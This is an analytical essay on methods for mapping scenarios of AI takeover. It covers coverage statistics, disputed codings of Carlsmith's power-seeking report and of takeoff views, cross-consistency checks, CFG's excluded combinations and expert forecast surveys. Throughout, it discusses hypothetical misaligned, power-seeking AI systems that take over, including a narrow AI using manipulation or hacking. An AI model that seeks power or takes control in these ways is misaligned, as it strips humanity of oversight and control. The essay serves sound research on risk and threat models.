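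The formulas suit open-ended lists better than fixed grids. For example, a team might draw scenarios at random from a long list and record each new way in which an AI takeover becomes irreversible. Suppose that after 50 scenarios, 12 of the recorded ways have appeared only once. The chance that the next scenario contains a new one is then about 12/50, or 24%, so it is worth reading more scenarios.

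### Which measures to report together

The right combination depends mainly on how many cells there are for each scenario.

| Grid | Most useful measures | Measures to treat with caution |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cells than scenarios | number of scenarios in every cell; effective number of cells | pair coverage, which will often be 100% |
| More cells than scenarios, up to several hundred | pair and triple coverage; largest empty regions; distance from each proposed gap to the nearest scenario | cell coverage, which mostly reflects the size of the corpus |
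| Thousands of cells or more | coverage for each pair of variables; largest empty regions | cell coverage and any claim about a single empty cell |

The team should give the number of scenarios and possible cells next to every percentage, and state whether the possible cells include combinations it considers inconsistent. For a small grid, it should also report how many cells would be empty by chance alone. Before it ranks any gaps, the team should fix the weights used to measure distance, the treatment of ordered values, and the rule for variables that a scenario doesn't mention. It should report Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates only if the scenarios are close to a random sample and the list of types is open-ended.

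If the team also publishes the full table of profiles, readers can recalculate every measure with their own weights, merge two values they consider equivalent, or drop a variable that repeats another.

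## How disputed codes change the result

Every measure of coverage depends on the codes being correct, but people who know the scenarios well sometimes disagree about them. In the 2021 comparison of takeover stories, the coding of one disputed document determines whether the table has any gaps.

### One report in one cell or in eight

The comparison linked Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to one story, *What failure looks like, part 2*, which is slow, multipolar and inner-misaligned. Another safety researcher objected that Carlsmith's analysis applied to all the stories. One of the two people behind the comparison largely agreed but made an exception for *Brain in a box*, where AI improves so suddenly that nobody has time to decide whether to deploy it. Carlsmith then replied that his analysis covered "basically all of these situations", whether fast or slow,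 unipolar or multipolar, outer- or inner-misaligned. He said it required only that the AI systems end up seeking power and that this causes an existential catastrophe.

| Where Carlsmith's report belongs | Cells it fills | Cells filled in the whole table |
|---|---|---|
| with one story | 1 | 6 of 8 |
| with every story except *Brain in a box* | 4 | 6 of 8 |
| with every combination | 8 | 8 of 8 |

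These figures count *Soft takeoff* as outer-misaligned. Counting it as both outer- and inner-misaligned adds one cell to each of the first two totals. But only Carlsmith's reading fills the last empty cell, which is for fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned scenarios.

The text gives some support to the narrow coding. Carlsmith describes the report as less focused than other work on extremely rapid progress or on one actor coming to dominate the world. It discusses at length why people would deploy a dangerous system, what they might learn from early failures and whether they could still correct them, all of which takes time. The report is also an argument in six premises rather than a story, and it never narrates a fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned takeover. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk*, which matches terms from both works and a dozen others, warns of this kind of mismatch.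 Its matches are only approximate because some entries are steps in an argument and others are items in a list.

The case for the broad coding is that the report raises the question of takeoff and leaves it open. Carlsmith distinguishes five kinds:

- fast takeoff
- discontinuous takeoff, which is much faster than past trends would predict
- concentrated takeoff, which leaves one actor far ahead
- an intelligence explosion
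- recursive self-improvement by a single system

The report assumes none of these, which, as the researcher who first objected pointed out, is different from assuming their opposites. Its premises are just as general. In the fifth, power-seeking grows "in aggregate" until humanity has permanently lost power, and one system or thousands could cause this. Even *Brain in a box* can fit, because the report treats a system that breaks out of its training environment as "unintentional deployment". On misalignment, the 2022 review of ten accounts put the report under both flawed feedback and badly generalised goals.

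A map of scenarios records which futures somebody has described, so a coder should enter "open" for all three variables in Carlsmith's report and leave it out of the main count. Carlsmith is still the best authority on which futures the argument covers, so a second count can include the report in all eight cells. In the main count, the fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned cell remains a gap, with a note that at least one general argument applies to it.

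### Three question marks

Issa Rice marked three codes as doubtful in the table of takeoff views: whether Robin Hanson expects an intelligence explosion, whether Eric Drexler does, and whether Drexler thinks one project could gain a decisive advantage. The table's four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, or cells, and there are eight ways to settle the three doubtful codes.

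| Hanson: explosion | Drexler: explosion | Drexler: decisive advantage | Occupied cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 4 |
| no | no | yes | 5 |
| no | yes | no | 4 |
| no | yes | yes | 4 |
| yes | no | no | 4 |
| yes | no | yes | 4 |
| yes | yes | no | 3 |
| yes | yes | yes | 3 |

Coverage ranges from 19% to 31%, although the views themselves haven't changed.

Hanson's writing supports coding an intelligence explosion as either "yes" or "no". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critique, quotes his prediction that an economy dominated by AI would grow much faster than today's, and that an even faster phase might follow within a year or two. This suggests an explosion, but the critique also quotes his estimate that the transition would take roughly a decade. In TheBlaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson says that once factories run by AIs can make human-level AIs, they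 can make everything they need to double, so the economy could double every few months. That growth would come mostly from making more AI, not better AI, so "no" fits slightly better if an intelligence explosion means AI improving AI.

"Yes" is the better-supported code for Drexler. In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, Drexler calls the automation of research and development the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. A later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, repeats the claim and says self-transforming agents have "no natural role" in the process. Rice's "No?" is right only if an explosion requires a single self-improving system, and Carlsmith explicitly drops that requirement.

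The question about decisive advantage is harder to settle. A world of many AI services suggests "no", but Drexler's update still treats the emergence of self-modifying superintelligent agents as a concern. The column in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* also combines two questions, whether one project can get massively ahead and whether the outcome is unipolar. Someone could answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

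The most defensible codes are probably "no" for Hanson, and "yes" and "no" for Drexler. These codes fill four cells, the same number as Rice's codes without the question marks. But they move Drexler from Hanson's cell to Christiano's, which the total doesn't show.

### What people mean by "slow takeoff"

Rice's table uses the label "slow takeoff" for both Christiano and Hanson, and some of the confusion comes from the term itself. According to AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom uses "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

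The same story can therefore get three different codes. Suppose world output doubles between 2030 and 2034 and then doubles again within a single year. Meanwhile, AI takes 18 months to go from matching the best human researchers to far exceeding people at everything. The takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, moderate by Bostrom's, and fast under the codebook's two-year threshold.

A "slow" takeoff can even bring powerful AI sooner than a "fast" one. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares a curve of gradual progress with one where AI stays weak until somebody has a single crucial insight late on. The gradual curve is higher at every point because AI is already quite capable before it reaches human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to be further in the future.

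In *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, the LessWrong writer Raemon complains that "slow takeoff" has made people argue past each other for years and could lead policymakers to confuse smooth progress with distant timelines. Raemon suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Coders should ignore an author's label and work from the dates and events in the text.

### Random errors fill cells and defaults empty them

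Disputes like these at least leave a trace. Ordinary coding errors often don't, and they can make a narrow literature look varied.

Suppose 50 scenarios all belong in the same cell of a grid with five yes-or-no variables, and each code has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that a scenario lands in a particular cell that differs from the right one on *k* variables is:

p = 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁻ᵏ

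The chance that at least one of the 50 lands there is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. Multiplying this by the number of cells at each distance gives the expected number that look occupied.

| Variables that differ | Cells | Chance for one scenario (p) | Chance that the cell looks occupied | Expected occupied cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 59% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 6.6% | 97% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.73% | 31% | 3.1 |
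| 3 | 10 | 0.08% | 4% | 0.4 |
| 4 or 5 | 6 | under 0.01% | under 0.5% | 0.02 |
| Total | 32 | | | 9.3 |

With a 10% error rate, about nine cells look occupied when only one is, so coverage appears to be 29% instead of 3%. Halving the error rate to 5% reduces the number of cells that look occupied to about six. Using the majority verdict of three coders who make independent errors reduces it to about five. Collecting more scenarios makes the problem worse, because each one is another chance for a mistake. With 200 scenarios and a 10% error rate, about 15 cells look occupied.

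Random errors can also create gaps, but mainly in a corpus that is spread thinly. If each of 32 scenarios occupied its own cell, the same 10% error rate would make about nine of the 32 cells look empty. Most literatures are probably more clustered than that, since authors tend to write similar stories.

Default values for silent variables usually have the opposite effect. Suppose each of 50 scenarios is equally likely to have any of the 32 profiles. If every text stated every value, the scenarios would occupy about 25 cells on average. Random errors would not change this average, because as many scenarios would move into each cell as out of it. But suppose each text has a 60% chance of omitting each variable, and the coder always fills the blank with that variable's default. Then only about 15 cells look occupied, and about 16 of the 50 scenarios end up in the cell where every value is the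 default, instead of one or two. The 83 environmental scenarios on Lauer's default point are a real example of this clustering.

The two biases can partly cancel out, so a plausible coverage figure doesn't prove that the right cells are occupied. Acknowledging that errors exist is not enough either. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) examines how mistakes by automated classifiers distort later statistical results. It also reviews published studies, recording separately whether each one mentioned such errors and whether it corrected for them. Similarly, a scenario team that reports 90% accuracy should estimate how many of its occupied cells could result from mistakes.

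### Merging and splitting values

A team can also change the number of gaps without changing its reading of any story. In the takeover table, leaving out any one of the three variables reduces the grid to four cells, all of them occupied. Merging two values can hide gaps too. If "fast" and "slow" become one value, the table no longer shows that a fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned story is missing.

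Splitting a value does the reverse. Suppose a team uses the 2021 comparison's ranking of training objectives to split "outer" into three values, for objectives that miss what people want slightly, moderately or badly. *Flash economy* and the outer version of *Brain in a box* belong with *Production web* under "badly", because their systems are trained to maximise production. *Soft takeoff* could have any of the three values, but it occupies one cell whichever it gets. The grid now has 16 cells, eight of them occupied, so coverage falls from 75% to 50% and the number of empty cells rises from two to eight.

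Some of the new gaps are useful. For example, no fast-takeoff story includes an AI whose objective is only slightly wrong, and a developer might well want to know whether a nearly correct objective would be good enough in a sudden takeoff. But the team should decide on such splits before it sees which cells are empty.

### Coders' convictions

Coders may also read their own beliefs about AI into a story. In *Flash economy*, for example, groups of AI systems agree to divide the Earth into sectors to avoid conflict. A coder who thinks such agreements always collapse might enter "unipolar" because they expect one system to win eventually. This leaves the table without any fast, multipolar story and raises the number of gaps from two to three. If the coder treats every multipolar story this way, half the grid is empty, and it looks as if nobody has written about a takeover by many systems.

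The belief is defensible. One researcher from the 2021 comparison set out two opposing intuitions. Economic reasoning suggests that a project would need a large share of the world's output or computing power to defeat everyone else, so several rivals could coexist for a long time. History suggests that people who start with almost nothing can gain enormous power within 20 years, as Hitler did after 1920. But a coder can't use either intuition to determine what happens in *Flash economy*, where the agreement keeps several systems in place.

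The same thing can happen with takeoff speed. Carlsmith reports meeting people who assume that existential risk from misaligned AI requires a takeoff that is fast, concentrated or otherwise dramatic. A coder who assumes this could easily enter "fast" for any story that ends in catastrophe, even if the text gives no dates. The map would then have no slow catastrophes, which would seem to confirm the coder's assumption.

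A team's convictions also affect which variables it chooses. People tend to notice the questions their own circle disagrees about. Rice left out calendar time for this reason, and the 2022 review excluded catastrophes caused mainly by poor human decisions, so neither table can show gaps in the areas it left out.

A reader of the 2021 comparison similarly objected that, by sorting only takeovers, the table hid how close some of them were to peaceful coexistence. Drexler's world of AI services, for instance, is not far from *Flash economy*. One of the researchers accepted that the boundary was somewhat blurred but expected most real outcomes to fall clearly on one side, with humans either keeping control of the future or steadily losing it. That prediction may be correct, but a team that wants to know whether anyone has written about the middle ground still needs a value for it, such as "shared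 control".

### Remedies and their limits

**Asking authors.** Carlsmith's reply settled in a few lines what others could only infer. But an author may remember a text as broader than it is, or may have changed position since writing it. General invitations to comment are also unreliable. The 2021 comparison still has "so far, no corrections" in its opening note, although Carlsmith's reply is in the comments below. A better method is to send each author the codes for their own scenario and ask whether the text describes, allows or rules out each value. The team then has to publish the answers in the table.

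Coders who expect different futures are likely to disagree where a code depends on their convictions. But pairing them won't reveal assumptions they share. For example, if both think of advanced AI as a set of agents with goals, that assumption may lead them to agree on a code for a story about AI tools that have no goals.

A team can give a scenario several codes by recording every value its text allows and marking the ones it actually describes. One public but unfinished spreadsheet of AI risk models does something similar, with entries such as "necessary", "possible" and "irrelevant" for Carlsmith's report. It uses a dash where an author gives no information and a blank where the compiler has not yet found any. Readers who disagree with an entry leave it in place and propose another in a comment. When every allowed value is recorded, vague texts fill the most cells, so the team should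 report coverage with and without the values that a text merely allows.

The most informative check is to list every defensible combination of codings, redraw the map for each one and count how often each cell stays empty. A coding is defensible if somebody can quote a passage that supports it. "Outer", "inner" and "both" are all defensible for *Soft takeoff*, as are both ways of counting Carlsmith's report, but "unipolar" is not defensible for *Flash economy*. Combining the three codings with the two ways of counting gives six maps of the takeover table.

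| Cell | Empty if Carlsmith's report is left out | Empty if it counts in every cell |
|---|---|---|
| fast, multipolar, inner | 3 of 3 maps | 0 of 3 |
| slow, unipolar, inner | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| slow, unipolar, outer | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| the other five | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The slow, unipolar, inner-misaligned cell looked like a gap when *Soft takeoff* counted as outer, but it is empty in only one of the six maps. The fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned cell is empty in three of the six, depending only on whether a general argument counts as a scenario. Rice's table has firmer gaps, because 11 of its 16 cells are empty under all eight ways of settling the question marks.

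Each disputed code with two options doubles the number of maps, so twenty such codes produce 1,048,576 maps, which a computer can still handle. With more codes, the team can sample a few thousand combinations at random. The team can also find the firmest gaps, the cells that are empty in every map, without making any maps. These are the cells where no scenario has a defensible profile.

Codes that depend on the same question should change together. For instance, if the polarity of five stories depends on whether an alliance of AI systems counts as one actor, the team needs only two versions of those codes, one for each answer, rather than the 32 combinations it would get by varying each story separately.

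The share of maps in which a cell is empty is not the probability that the cell is a real gap, because the share depends on how many alternative codings the team listed, and some codings have much better support than others. The team should therefore settle the list before it looks at the results, and publish the passage behind each alternative. Recomputing the maps can't correct an error that nobody has noticed or add a scenario that the search missed.

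## Deciding what an empty combination means

A corpus of takeover stories contains no scenarios with aligned AI because the team's selection criteria excluded them. Those empty cells are not evidence that nobody has written such scenarios. An analyst has to rule out explanations like this one before calling an empty cell a gap. The table lists six explanations in a sensible order for checking them.

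| Why the cell is empty | AI example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus definition excludes it | an aligned outcome in a corpus of takeover stories | the inclusion rule responsible |
| Its values contradict each other | AI never reaches human level, but takeoff is fast | the definitions that clash |
| Somebody judged it implausible | a US–China arms race before AI can speed up AI research much | who judged it, when and why |
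| Somebody judged it irrelevant | powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale | the purpose it did not serve |
| Somebody described it outside the corpus | takeover by a narrow AI, which is missing from the seven stories in the 2021 comparison but appears in the follow-up | the text, and whether it qualifies for the corpus |
| Nobody seems to have written it | most of the "other" catastrophes that AI safety researchers described in a 2020 survey | where the team searched, and until what date |

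The analyst can usually check the first two explanations using only the inclusion rules and the codebook. An analyst who judges a combination "implausible" or "irrelevant" should still keep searching for it, because authors write stories that other people find implausible or useless.

Stories that one corpus excludes may be common elsewhere. Cappelen and Goldstein's *AI Survival Stories* classifies the ways humanity could survive the threat from AI. It starts from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they will then destroy humanity. Each survival story is a way for the argument to fail. None of these stories could appear in the 2021 comparison, so a column for aligned outcomes added to its table would be empty.

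The fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned cell in that table is a harder case. It describes a takeover, so the corpus definition allows it. Its values don't contradict each other, since *Flash economy* is both fast and multipolar, and its AI systems could have learned goals of their own. One of the researchers behind the comparison thought that a faster takeoff makes a multipolar outcome less likely, but by a highly uncertain amount, which is too weak a reason to rule the cell out. The cell is also relevant, because a better training objective might not prevent such a takeover. The remaining step is to search outside the corpus, and an obvious text to check is the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which appeared five years after the comparison.

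### Comparing values two at a time

Cross-consistency assessment, the pairwise check in morphological analysis, is the standard way to find contradictory and implausible cells. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes how a working group does this. For each pair of variables, the group first asks whether they constrain each other directly. If they don't, it leaves the whole block of value pairs blank. If they do, it asks whether each pair of values could exist together, without considering which value causes the other.

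The group gives each pair one of three marks: a good fit, possible but on the boundary, or impossible. It also records the type of reason:

- **Formal:** the values contradict each other by definition. In a model of Sweden's bomb shelter programme, "only largest cities" clashed with the same shelter quality for everyone.
- **Empirical:** experience or current technology rules the pair out. For example, a strategy of preventing the hazard itself does not work for earthquakes, at least not yet.
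- **Normative:** the pair is possible but undesirable. Swedish fire chiefs thought it bad policy to give specialised equipment to rescue services without proper training.

*General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) adds that analysts must use normative constraints carefully and label them clearly. Someone looking for gaps should not use them to strike out cells at all, because people write many scenarios to warn about undesirable futures.

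In the grid used for *Sprint* and *Handover*, a fast takeoff with strong governance should be marked "possible but on the boundary" rather than impossible. The codebook counts governance as strong if anyone outside the developers has the legal power to block the leading project. A fast takeoff leaves little time to use that power but does not remove it, so all eight cells with this pair stay in the grid.

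A fast takeoff may indirectly make misaligned AI more likely, by leaving developers less time for testing. Ritchey warns that treating such indirect links as direct ones constrains the model twice and can eliminate possible futures. A tendency is also not enough to rule out a combination, because a fast takeoff with aligned AI would still be possible even if most fast takeoffs went badly.

Sometimes a value is incompatible with every value of another variable. For example, if AI never reaches human level, takeoff can be neither fast nor slow. Ritchey solves this by adding a value such as "not relevant", which serves the same purpose as the codebook's "inapplicable".

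Checking pairs can also miss a contradiction among three values. Suppose a combination includes a treaty that bans all large training runs, universal compliance with treaties, and a large training run. Any two of these can occur together, but all three cannot. A cell that passes the pairwise check may still be impossible, so somebody has to read the whole combination before recommending it to a writer.

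### The combinations that CFG discarded

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) assessed both pairs and triplets when it reduced the 512 combinations of its nine yes-or-no parameters. It published four exclusions. Their effect can be counted by splitting the parameters into groups that share a rule:

- Automated AI research, scalable alignment and US–China rivalry have eight combinations, of which five survive.
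- A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead and a multilateral agreement have eight, of which seven survive.
- Powerful open models and guardrails against misuse have four, of which three survive.
- No rule affects economically useful agents, so both values survive.

This leaves 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations, or 41% of the original 512. Ritchey reports that 1–10% of combinations remain in most models, but that many more often remain in models of the long-term future because it is hard to rule much out so far ahead.

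The four rules have different kinds of justification. The last column counts the combinations that would come back if CFG dropped only that rule.

| Excluded combination | Main reason | Combinations it covers | Excluded by this rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no multilateral agreement | inconsistent | 64 | 30 |
| US–China rivalry escalates, AI research not automated | implausible | 128 | 42 |
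| No scalable alignment, AI research not automated | less relevant | 128 | 42 |
| Powerful open models, insufficient guardrails (as printed) | less relevant | 128 | 70 |

If CFG had used only the first two rules, 336 combinations would have survived. It discarded 126 of these, or 42% of all the combinations it discarded, only because it considered them less useful for its readers.

**Inconsistent.** As the discussion of codebook errors showed, this rule makes sense if the front-runner is American and a narrow lead means less than a year. But if a Chinese developer is two years ahead, the leading American developer is still literally "less than 1 year ahead" of it. The rule then deletes every future in which China has a clear lead and no agreement exists, even though such a future isn't contradictory.

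**Implausible.** CFG argues that AI would probably not become enough of a national security priority for an arms race unless it was already accelerating AI research. That forecast is reasonable, but governments can also race towards a technology they only expect to work. The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942, months before anyone produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. CFG's definition of escalating rivalry requires only that both governments have launched big projects to outpace each other, so an analyst could reasonably mark this pair as unlikely and keep it.

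If AI research is not automated, CFG expects AI systems to be less capable and agentic, which makes alignment less critical. That is a good reason not to write separate versions with and without a solution to alignment, but the rule keeps the version with a solution and deletes the other. Taken literally, it excludes the world of April 2025, when CFG finished its work, since nobody had automated AI research or found a method for aligning systems beyond human ability. Merging the two versions would have left the same total of 210 without implying that weak AI comes with solved alignment.

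CFG left out the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse because it is less relevant when nothing goes wrong, "not because it is unlikely". However, the printed code reverses the guardrails value. Correcting it would still leave 210 combinations, but 70 of them, a third, would be different. Even the corrected code would not quite match the prose, because the guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools, and none of the nine parameters measures whether anybody misuses an open model.

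### When a choice starts to look like an impossibility

These reasons are lost when someone else codes the finished scenarios. CFG supplies 10 of the 29 or more storylines in the five documents counted earlier, so its choices could easily shape a map based on them. A reader might notice that powerful open models lead to misuse in every scenario on that map, and conclude that experts think powerful open models without misuse are impossible. A team building a new grid might then exclude that combination and cite the lack of such stories as evidence.

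Readers can avoid this mistake if they go back to CFG's published method. CFG discarded 302 combinations as "inconsistent, implausible, or irrelevant", often for more than one of these reasons, but did not list them with a reason for each. It then merged the remaining 210 into about ten groups of similar futures, and acknowledges that this eliminated some nuanced variations. Around 200 combinations are therefore missing from the final set even though they passed every rule.

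A team can prevent the confusion by keeping every excluded cell in its published table, with the reason next to it. Ritchey recommends recording reasons during the assessment, because people soon forget or confuse them. Each entry also needs a date, because the reason may stop applying. For example, CFG based its rule about front-runners partly on companies leading AI development "at the moment", which could change if governments took over.

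When someone has judged a cell implausible, who judged it matters as much as when. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the *International AI Safety Report* on whether humans will lose control of AI within the next several years. Some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. A team that removed whatever its members found implausible could therefore delete either most scenarios with an AI takeover or most scenarios without one.

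### Weighing gaps by expert probability

If many cells are still empty after these checks, an analyst could rank them by how likely experts think each combination is. This requires probabilities for whole combinations, which few surveys provide. Kilian and colleagues, for example, collected ratings only for single values, such as 45 out of 100 for a fast takeoff and 43 for strong international governance. Even if these were probabilities, the chance of both together could be anything from 0 to 43%.

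In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey about complete scenarios to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". According to the summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, each named scenario received an average probability between 15% and 18%, and "other" received 25%. One of the researchers behind the 2021 comparison gave more detailed averages from the unpublished full paper.

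| Scenario | Average probability, given an AI existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (a version of *Brain in a box*) | 16% |
| *What failure looks like, part 1* | 18% |
| *What failure looks like, part 2* | 16% |
| The three takeover stories together | 49% |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The figures for the three stories add up to 50% instead of 49% because of how the survey team calculated the combined average. By this estimate, a corpus limited to those stories would miss about half the probability. Some of the missing half may belong to similar stories, since several respondents described their "other" scenario as a variation on one of the three.

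Although the averages were similar, respondents disagreed strongly. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which describes the full paper, reports that people in government and policy worried slightly more about war and misuse, and people in technology slightly more about technical failures. A scenario writer would therefore get different advice from different experts about which gaps to fill.

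The questions were also ambiguous. The survey team accepted that its scenarios might overlap. Its definition of an AI catastrophe also included disasters that better use of AI would have prevented, so a nuclear war in 2050 could count if an aligned AI would have stopped it. The team did not know whether respondents had read the definition that way.

The answers also don't show how likely the fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned cell is. The survey described *What failure looks like, part 2* as several AI systems that learn to seek influence, without giving a speed. Respondents could have counted a fast version under that scenario or under "other", so the cell's share could be from 0% to 41% (16% + 25%).

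### What newer panels add

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI experts, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public about the future of AI. In May and June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these median expert forecasts.

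| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An analyst needs conditional forecasts like these because multiplying each by the probability of its condition gives the probability of the combination. The panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, gives a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The probability of a catastrophe by 2100 would then be about 2.3% (23% × 10%) in combination with rapid progress and 0.6% in combination with slow progress.

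However, the 23% and 28% are estimates of the share of the panel that would later choose each description as the best match for AI progress, so they are not really probabilities. Someone who was certain that progress would be borderline, and that a quarter of the panel would call it rapid, would have answered 25% for rapid. The catastrophe forecasts don't match the codebook either, because a terrorist attack using AI could count as a catastrophe in the forecasts, while a bloodless takeover would not.

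In an earlier wave, in April and May 2026, panelists forecast whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that this will happen and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. These figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039 (80% × 25%), so an analyst who trusts the panel would first look for gaps among stories where AGI arrives later.

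The AI Futures Project's forecasters would recommend the opposite, since their November 2026 forecasts place comparable AI much earlier, though LEAP's definition of AGI also requires it to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The LEAP panel may also be updating its forecasts too slowly. In May, an AI model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.1 hours. The median expert expected the best model to reach only 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

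Expert panels are most useful for testing a claim that something is implausible. For example, the LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, which is a reason not to rule out futures that combine early advanced AI with strong governance. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count as restricting a first release, because the models were already public, but it makes the combination harder to dismiss.

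Probabilities of separate risks are harder to use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, held over three rounds in late 2025. The experts saw each other's reasons between rounds and could revise their answers. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments continue their existing practices. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5%.

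These figures can't serve as weights for cells, because one future can contain several of the risks. If the eighteen risks given at least 10% were mutually exclusive, their probabilities would add up to more than 100%. Damage of over $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe, a much lower threshold than LEAP's. But Saeri and colleagues also asked about a future with pragmatic safety measures, and five risks remained above 10%. Stories in which governments act sensibly and disaster still follows therefore belong on a list of gaps.

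No panel's judgment alone should be enough to delete a cell. A low average can hide a minority with good reasons to disagree, and an unlikely future may matter more than a likely one if it would be much worse. The analyst can rank the gaps separately for each group of forecasters and see which stay near the top.

### What happens when someone fills a gap

Writing to fill a gap can produce adaptations of existing stories, as it did with all four new stories in the follow-up to the 2021 comparison.

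| New story | Starting point | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Soft takeoff and decisive strategic advantage by narrow AI* | *Soft takeoff* | a system needs much less ability to take over |
| *Compounding Disasters* | *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | stronger competitive pressure, worse decisions, and early failures that do serious damage |
| *Automated War* | *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | military competition, and AI systems that misjudge one another |
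| *Failed Production Web* | *Production web* | the AI systems defraud and finally attack one another, and the war kills humans as a side effect |

None of the four fills the original table's fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned cell, because all of them start from slow-takeoff stories. The writers varied the follow-up's new variables but not the original three. This is a natural way to explore new ideas, but a team that wants to fill a particular gap has to start from the empty cell.

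The narrow-AI story answers the researchers' request for stories about narrow AI with goals, but it is only one paragraph long. The system's "single good trick" could be manipulation, a deadly technology or a way to break into other systems. The story depends on society having a weakness that a narrow system can exploit, rather than on one project pulling far ahead.

In a comment on the follow-up, one of its writers called this contrast a matter of degree. Some weaknesses are already known, such as vulnerability to viruses and manipulation, so finding one might take less research than the original *Soft takeoff* requires. But tools such as persuasion might have hard limits, and then one trick would not be enough. A longer version of the story would have to name the weakness and explain why nobody fixed it in time.

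No such version seems to have appeared since. Recent reviews are a poor place to look for one because they often focus on general systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) surveys models of how humans could lose control, but it excludes narrow AI, as its title indicates. A corpus built from its references would have an empty column for narrow systems by construction.

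One objection to filling gaps this way is that the resulting stories are arbitrary. A grid can contain any number of combinations, and a skilled writer can invent a reason for almost any of them to occur. Readers may then take the story too seriously because a systematic method produced it.

The objection is right that a list of values is not yet a story. The combination "narrow AI takes over" gives no cause, and the follow-up had to supply one. Ritchey's procedure offers some protection, because a group that marks a pair as possible should expect to be asked for an example. If the group can offer only a chain of coincidences, the cell can stay on the map without anyone writing it up.

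But choosing stories without a grid is arbitrary too. Respondents to the 2020 survey gave *Superintelligence* about the same average probability as the other four named scenarios, although that scenario had received far more scrutiny. A grid at least makes writers consider futures that are not already famous. They can then ask, as CFG did of its own groups of scenarios, whether changing a value alters what the story implies or only its details. Adding a treaty in force to *Sprint* passes this check if the inspectors have some chance of acting within those few weeks, or if their failure shows negotiators what a treaty would need. If every event and decision stayed the same, filling the cell would raise coverage without giving anyone a new future to plan for.
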